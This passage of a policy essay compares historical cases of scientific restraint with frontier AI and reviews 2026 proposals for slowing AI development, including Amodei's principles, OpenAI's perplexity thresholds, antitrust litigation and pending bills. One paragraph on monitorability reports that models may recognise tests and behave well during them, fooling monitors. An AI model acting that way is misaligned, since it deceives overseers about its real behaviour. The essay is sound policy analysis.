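| Edited embryos | Many laboratories | Modest, with new investment in 2025 | Low until somebody talks | Strong opposition to pregnancies | Bans in more than 70 countries |
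| Mirror life | None yet | Very little | Probably high during the years of preparation | Wide opposition to whole organisms | Mostly general safety rules |
| Frontier AI | About ten companies | Companies worth more than $1 trillion each | High for releases, low for training and internal use | Divided | Patchy, and stalled in the United States |

The number of groups able to do the work only partly explains whether they hold back. In early 1939, only two groups could do the crucial fission experiment, and they still failed to agree on restraint. Many laboratories can edit an embryo, yet hardly any have tried to start a pregnancy with one. Frontier AI has few enough developers for an agreement to be practical, but the fission case shows that this doesn't guarantee one.

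How people are rewarded seems to matter more. Academic scientists compete for credit and usually have to publish to get it, so journals and funders can enforce a rule. Scientists can also receive credit later, which is why Szilard and Breit offered to preserve the dates of withheld papers. AI developers compete for revenue. They can profit from a model without publishing how they made it, and if they delay its release by six weeks, they can't get those six weeks of sales back. A scheme to compensate cautious companies would have to pay them or slow their rivals too.

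Financial pressure against restraint is stronger in frontier AI than in any of the four cases. The closest comparison is recombinant DNA after 1976, when scientists still supported the rules in general but some broke or avoided them to win the race for insulin. Most AI developers are also private companies, so the government can't restrain them by attaching conditions to research grants, the NIH's main tool. It has to pass laws or control something they need, such as chips.

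The public can see when a company releases a model, but not always when it trains one. OpenAI resumed training in October 2026 and told the public three weeks later. A company could also use a powerful model in-house for months without the public knowing, much as He Jiankui's experiment stayed hidden from most people until the children were born. But a large training run needs a huge number of chips, which makes it harder to hide than embryo editing.

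Professional norms offer a little more hope for restraint in AI. Some of the people asking for it are giving something up themselves, as Berg and Adamala did. Dario Amodei, for example, delayed Anthropic's own training run. But AI developers are more divided than Berg's colleagues, who broadly agreed that the question deserved a pause. Mark Zuckerberg, for one, sees no need for an industry-wide slowdown. AI researchers also disagree about how large the risk is, and many own shares in the companies they would be slowing down.

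Even a good law may not be enough if nobody can detect violations. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares Asilomar, which individual scientists organised, with the Biological Weapons Convention, an international treaty that took effect a month later. The treaty had far more authority but no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining. Governments that expect an advantage from AI would have the same temptation to cheat.

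The cases also differ in how much damage one violation can do. He Jiankui edited the genomes of three children, which was serious for them but didn't undermine the norm for everyone else. A single mirror bacterium, once released, might be impossible to contain. If the most dangerous AI systems are similarly hard to contain, a norm could fail completely even if nearly everyone followed it.

These four cases are a small, non-random sample. People remember Szilard because somebody built the bomb, and He Jiankui because he announced what he had done. If chemists had lost interest in mirror cells in 2015, hardly anyone would now count them as a technology that people decided against. Counting famous cases, like listing simultaneous inventions, therefore probably makes restraint look less effective than it is.

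Counts of successful restraint can also be too high. Some technologies that people appear to have restrained may have been too difficult or not worth the money, and secret violations don't get counted. If no one has built a mirror bacterium by 2040, it will be hard to tell whether the warning prevented it or the chemistry was harder than Adamala and her colleagues thought.

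## Proposals to make restraint joint

Academic biologists could hold one another back through journals and grants, but AI developers have nothing like that. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026 and now want limits that would also cover their rivals. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that OpenAI increasingly makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies keep to comparable standards. In the race models, this uncertainty is enough to make a worried developer race.

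In July 2026, senior staff from several leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*. Like Berg and his colleagues in 1974, the signatories wanted limits on their own work, but the letter was not binding.

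In September Amodei proposed three steps, not necessarily in this order. Each company would let in embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The evaluators matter most for checking the other two steps, because someone with an employee's access can see whether a company is keeping its commitments. Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

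On 30 November he and OpenAI each published a more detailed plan. Amodei's relies on a law and OpenAI's on common standards.

### Amodei's five principles

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion column, nevertheless gives a clear list of the five principles:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it in-house, and disclose serious incidents.
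2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each, and block training or use of models that passed a threshold without them.

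For the fifth proposal, Amodei suggests using the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that already evaluates models. He prefers blocking particular models to capping compute. This proposal is the strongest of the five because the agency could also act before a disaster was imminent.

The wait is the most original of these proposals. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If a company finished four such models a year, waits of 60 to 90 days would total 240 to 360 days, so its AI research would depend on the previous model for most or nearly all of the year. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would total 56 days.

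How much this would slow a company depends on how much of its progress comes from AI. METR estimates, according to Freedom Bunker, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in November as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI doing AI research accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. On those figures, a ban on using AI for AI research would cut Anthropic's pace from 2 to about 1.2 times the old rate. The wait would cut it by much less, since the previous model stays available. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI calls the proposed waits "too fast" and thinks nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The arithmetic supports him, because a company that is always one model behind in its research still gets a better model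 to do research with each time.

Embedded evaluators could check that a developer had waited by looking at which model wrote which code. Deciding which models the rule covers would be harder. A developer could improve its model in many small steps and argue that no version was "significantly more capable" than the last. Developers would also be tempted to interpret the likely exemption for safety work too broadly, since making a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful.

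Mowshowitz supports the risk assessments but doubts that anyone could write the requirement so that xAI or Meta couldn't game it. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another for its own use. Redactions also limit public oversight, and Freedom Bunker says Anthropic's removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Common Dreams also reports a deeper objection from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, so even an honest regulator with full access could approve a dangerous one. They worry that companies would continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This is a good argument against trusting the tests too much, but a weaker one against having them, unless Congress were willing to order the complete stop that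 the AI Futures Project would prefer instead.

### OpenAI's capability thresholds

OpenAI proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. These limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they want every frontier developer to make the same commitment.

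They would measure capability partly by perplexity. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. To score the model on a test text, OpenAI takes the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, averages these logarithms, and drops the minus sign. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 means it gave the right token a probability of about 37% (on a geometric average). Pachocki expects the next new abilities at scores of 0.68 to 0.70, which correspond to about 50%.

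Developers can track this measure during a training run and stop before they reach a limit, whereas many dangerous abilities show up only when somebody tests for them. But Pachocki, quoted in Mint's *Explained*, acknowledges several weaknesses. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular task, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could achieve. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements in the score will mean larger jumps in ability, so evenly spaced limits could allow bigger and bigger jumps.

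According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief shares Pachocki's worry that companies' perplexity scores are hard to compare, and Google DeepMind researchers point out that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. An independent tester could make the scores much easier to compare by running every company's model on the same secret text and adjusting for differences in how models divide text into tokens.

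Cheating would be harder to prevent. Companies usually want their models to do well on tests, but a company facing a limit would want its model to look weaker. It could train the model without the kind of text the tester uses. Or it could stop pretraining just short of the limit and improve the model through reinforcement learning, since perplexity does not reflect those gains. OpenAI would use other evaluations too, but has not decided which ones.

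The first threshold would depend on monitorability, meaning whether developers can reliably tell what a model is doing. Today they rely heavily on reading its chain of thought, and Pachocki suggests that the first milestone could be a successor to this method. He also expects current ways of checking alignment to get worse and models to get better at recognizing tests, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. A monitor might therefore look reliable because the model recognizes the test and behaves well during it. A company that judges its own monitors also has a strong incentive to be optimistic about them.

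InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. Amodei's plan differs mainly in giving an agency the power to say no, but it leaves the agency to choose the measurements. The two plans could work together, with perplexity as one of the agency's measurements. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), neither OpenAI's post of 22 November nor TechCrunch's report on it mentions any other developer agreeing.

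### When rivals agree to slow down

Even if other developers agreed, the agreement might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and rivals agreeing to produce less is a textbook example. If the leading AI companies agreed to improve their models more slowly, subscribers would pay the same price for a worse model than they would otherwise have had.

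Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini made that argument in September, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They object to what happened on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's essay within hours. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. They also cite the employees' letter as a sign that coordination had begun in July. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal on AI* reports that, in the plaintiffs' view, competition law doesn't let rivals decide together that competing has become too risky.

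That argument has a strong precedent. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price, and rejected the society's defence that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies agreed to something. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint built from public statements, and praising a rival's essay falls far short of promising to delay a model. The companies' later behaviour doesn't look much like a cartel's either, given how many models Google released that autumn. A signed version of OpenAI's common limits would be much easier to challenge, because it would be an explicit agreement among competitors not to improve their products past a certain point.

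Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem and asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which he didn't think officials would need to join. The legal risk depends largely on what the companies discuss. A judge is unlikely to object to two companies comparing ways to secure a sandbox, but Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, takes the request to cover joint limits on the pace of development. Companies would be safer with an exemption passed by Congress, because an agency's promise not to prosecute wouldn't normally stop private customers from suing.

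Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He is right about embedded evaluators, since each company can admit them without asking anyone, but he may be too relaxed about shared limits.

American courts generally protect companies from antitrust liability when they jointly lobby for a law, even one that would reduce competition. This gives developers a legal reason to prefer regulation to a private pact. They also have a practical reason, because a law covers companies that would never have signed a pact.

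### What exists by December 2026

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei welcomed it but warned that a single company backing out of its commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

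The United States and China agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. A hotline could keep one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit anyone's training. Chinese state media have been unenthusiastic about Amodei's wider plan. Tom's Hardware quotes *China Daily* as saying that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global".

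State laws go further because companies have to obey them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but don't limit how fast they develop AI. The White House has asked Congress to override some state AI laws, as Mondaq's *White House Releases National AI Legislative Framework* describes. In May, Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a narrower one about how organisations use AI.

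The federal government has mostly asked for cooperation. In June Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to models up to 30 days before a wider release. *Free to Build* (aicentral, 2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and that the administration shelved it after lobbying by Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Three months later Musk publicly agreed with Amodei that developers should slow down.

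Members of Congress have proposed tougher rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would make the largest developers hire licensed outside assessors. It defines these as companies that have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years, according to amuse's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. A bill by Democrat Ted Lieu would require companies to report incidents and prepare responses ranging from a slowdown to a complete shutdown (Mandiner, *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött*, 2026). Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an older proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal for compulsory federal testing.

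Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* explains that outside evaluators, paid by the developers, would have 72 hours to notify the Commerce Department of an imminent threat. The department could then ask a judge to suspend the model, and no other agency could intervene. The table compares what each proposal would allow.

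| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill (2025) | The Department of Energy | Before release, if the developer hasn't complied with federal testing |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | The federal government, with review by the courts | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Congress, through the ban itself | Permanently for superintelligence; for other advanced development, until comprehensive rules exist |
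| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Imminent threat of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people |
| Amodei's outline (November 2026) | A qualified agency | Once a model passes a capability threshold without the required safeguards |

The last two rows come from the same company about a month apart, and the second is far stricter. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs, said the October draft left out things the company would like in law, partly because the ideas about pacing were too new to turn into legal language. Mowshowitz disagreed in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, arguing that a company that circulates a draft shows Congress what it would settle for.

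Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January lapses, so its sponsors will have to start again under the new Democratic majorities.

### China, capture and the regulators

Opponents most often object that an American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies. Hot Air cites a ranking in which Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra, although other tests show a much larger gap. It also mentions that 33 researchers from ByteDance and Chinese research institutions published a road map towards recursive self-improvement two days before Amodei's first essay.

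METR's estimate gives a rough idea of how much progress American developers might lose. If a company gave up AI research assistants altogether and its pace fell from 2 to 1.2, it would make about 7 months' progress in a year instead of 12. Those five months are a large part of a lead of six to nine months, but Amodei's wait would slow developers much less. They therefore seem able to wait in this way for a year or two and keep their lead, though they might lose it under an open-ended freeze on stronger models, which the fifth principle could also produce. Amodei wants tighter export controls partly to give developers more time for such a wait.

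The second objection is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can afford compliance more easily than new ones. Hot Air published a complaint that Anthropic's draft counts any model trained with 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, though today's leading models use about a hundred times more. But the framework on which Anthropic based the draft also required more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, according to Quartz (2026). If the draft kept that condition, it would not much affect most start-ups.

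The assessors are a more serious worry. Hot Air claims that the outside groups able to evaluate frontier models are in effect Anthropic's associates, because they come from the same movement and share its funders. The column adds a lot of gossip, and common friends don't prove that an evaluator is dishonest, but very few people can do this work, and developers would be paying some of them. amuse worries about delay as well as bias, because if only three firms qualified and each appointment took nine months, the shortage would work like a ban. The FRONTIER Act would have government auditors check every year whether there were enough independent assessors, which is a sensible precaution but wouldn't increase their number.

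Other critics distrust the government more than the companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The export order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June shows that officials can misuse an imprecise legal tool. Lieu called it embarrassing that the Commerce Department had to rely on an export law, but he concluded that the government needs a proper procedure.

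Officials could also fail by doing nothing. In September Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". An agency that answers to a president with that opinion might never block anything, however good the law is. Independent testing and a right of appeal would help against overreach, but they can't make a reluctant agency act.

### Which proposals would change a rival's choice

A proposal changes a rival's incentives if the penalty for breaking the rule is larger than what the rival expects to gain. In the first payoff table, without a disaster, a penalty of more than 4 points for racing makes slowing the better choice whatever the other developer does. If regulators caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed 8 points. So a strict law with no inspectors may achieve less than a milder one with good inspectors.

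By this standard, Amodei's fourth and fifth principles, which so far exist only in an essay, would matter most if Congress passed them, because a company that ignored them could lose the use of a model worth billions of dollars. The wait would be easier to apply than the thresholds, because it requires a date and a record of what the model did, while the thresholds require somebody to judge how dangerous the model is.

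Embedded evaluators could make restraint easier without penalising anyone, by letting each company know what the others are doing. With a 20% risk of disaster, the developer in the payoff table needed to be only 62% sure that its rival would slow. Evaluators might provide that much confidence if companies let them see enough and let them report what they find. Embedding evaluators is also the only one of Amodei's three steps that companies have begun to take.

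OpenAI's thresholds, its promise never to build uncontrollable superintelligence, and the White House Accord are statements of intent. A company that broke them would suffer some embarrassment and perhaps lose some staff. That gives companies some reason to comply, but OpenAI's board and Anthropic's old promise to pause were stronger commitments, and both gave way. The thresholds could still become important if a government adopted them, because a law about pacing would need measurable criteria.

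Anthropic can do more than anyone else to show whether its proposals are serious. Amodei has promised to make legislation one of his top priorities as chief executive. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI likes the essay but points out that the only federal bill Anthropic has backed contained almost none of what it proposes. He predicts that the company will keep opposing strong laws, and suggests that someone write the bill the essay describes so that Anthropic has to say publicly whether it supports that bill.
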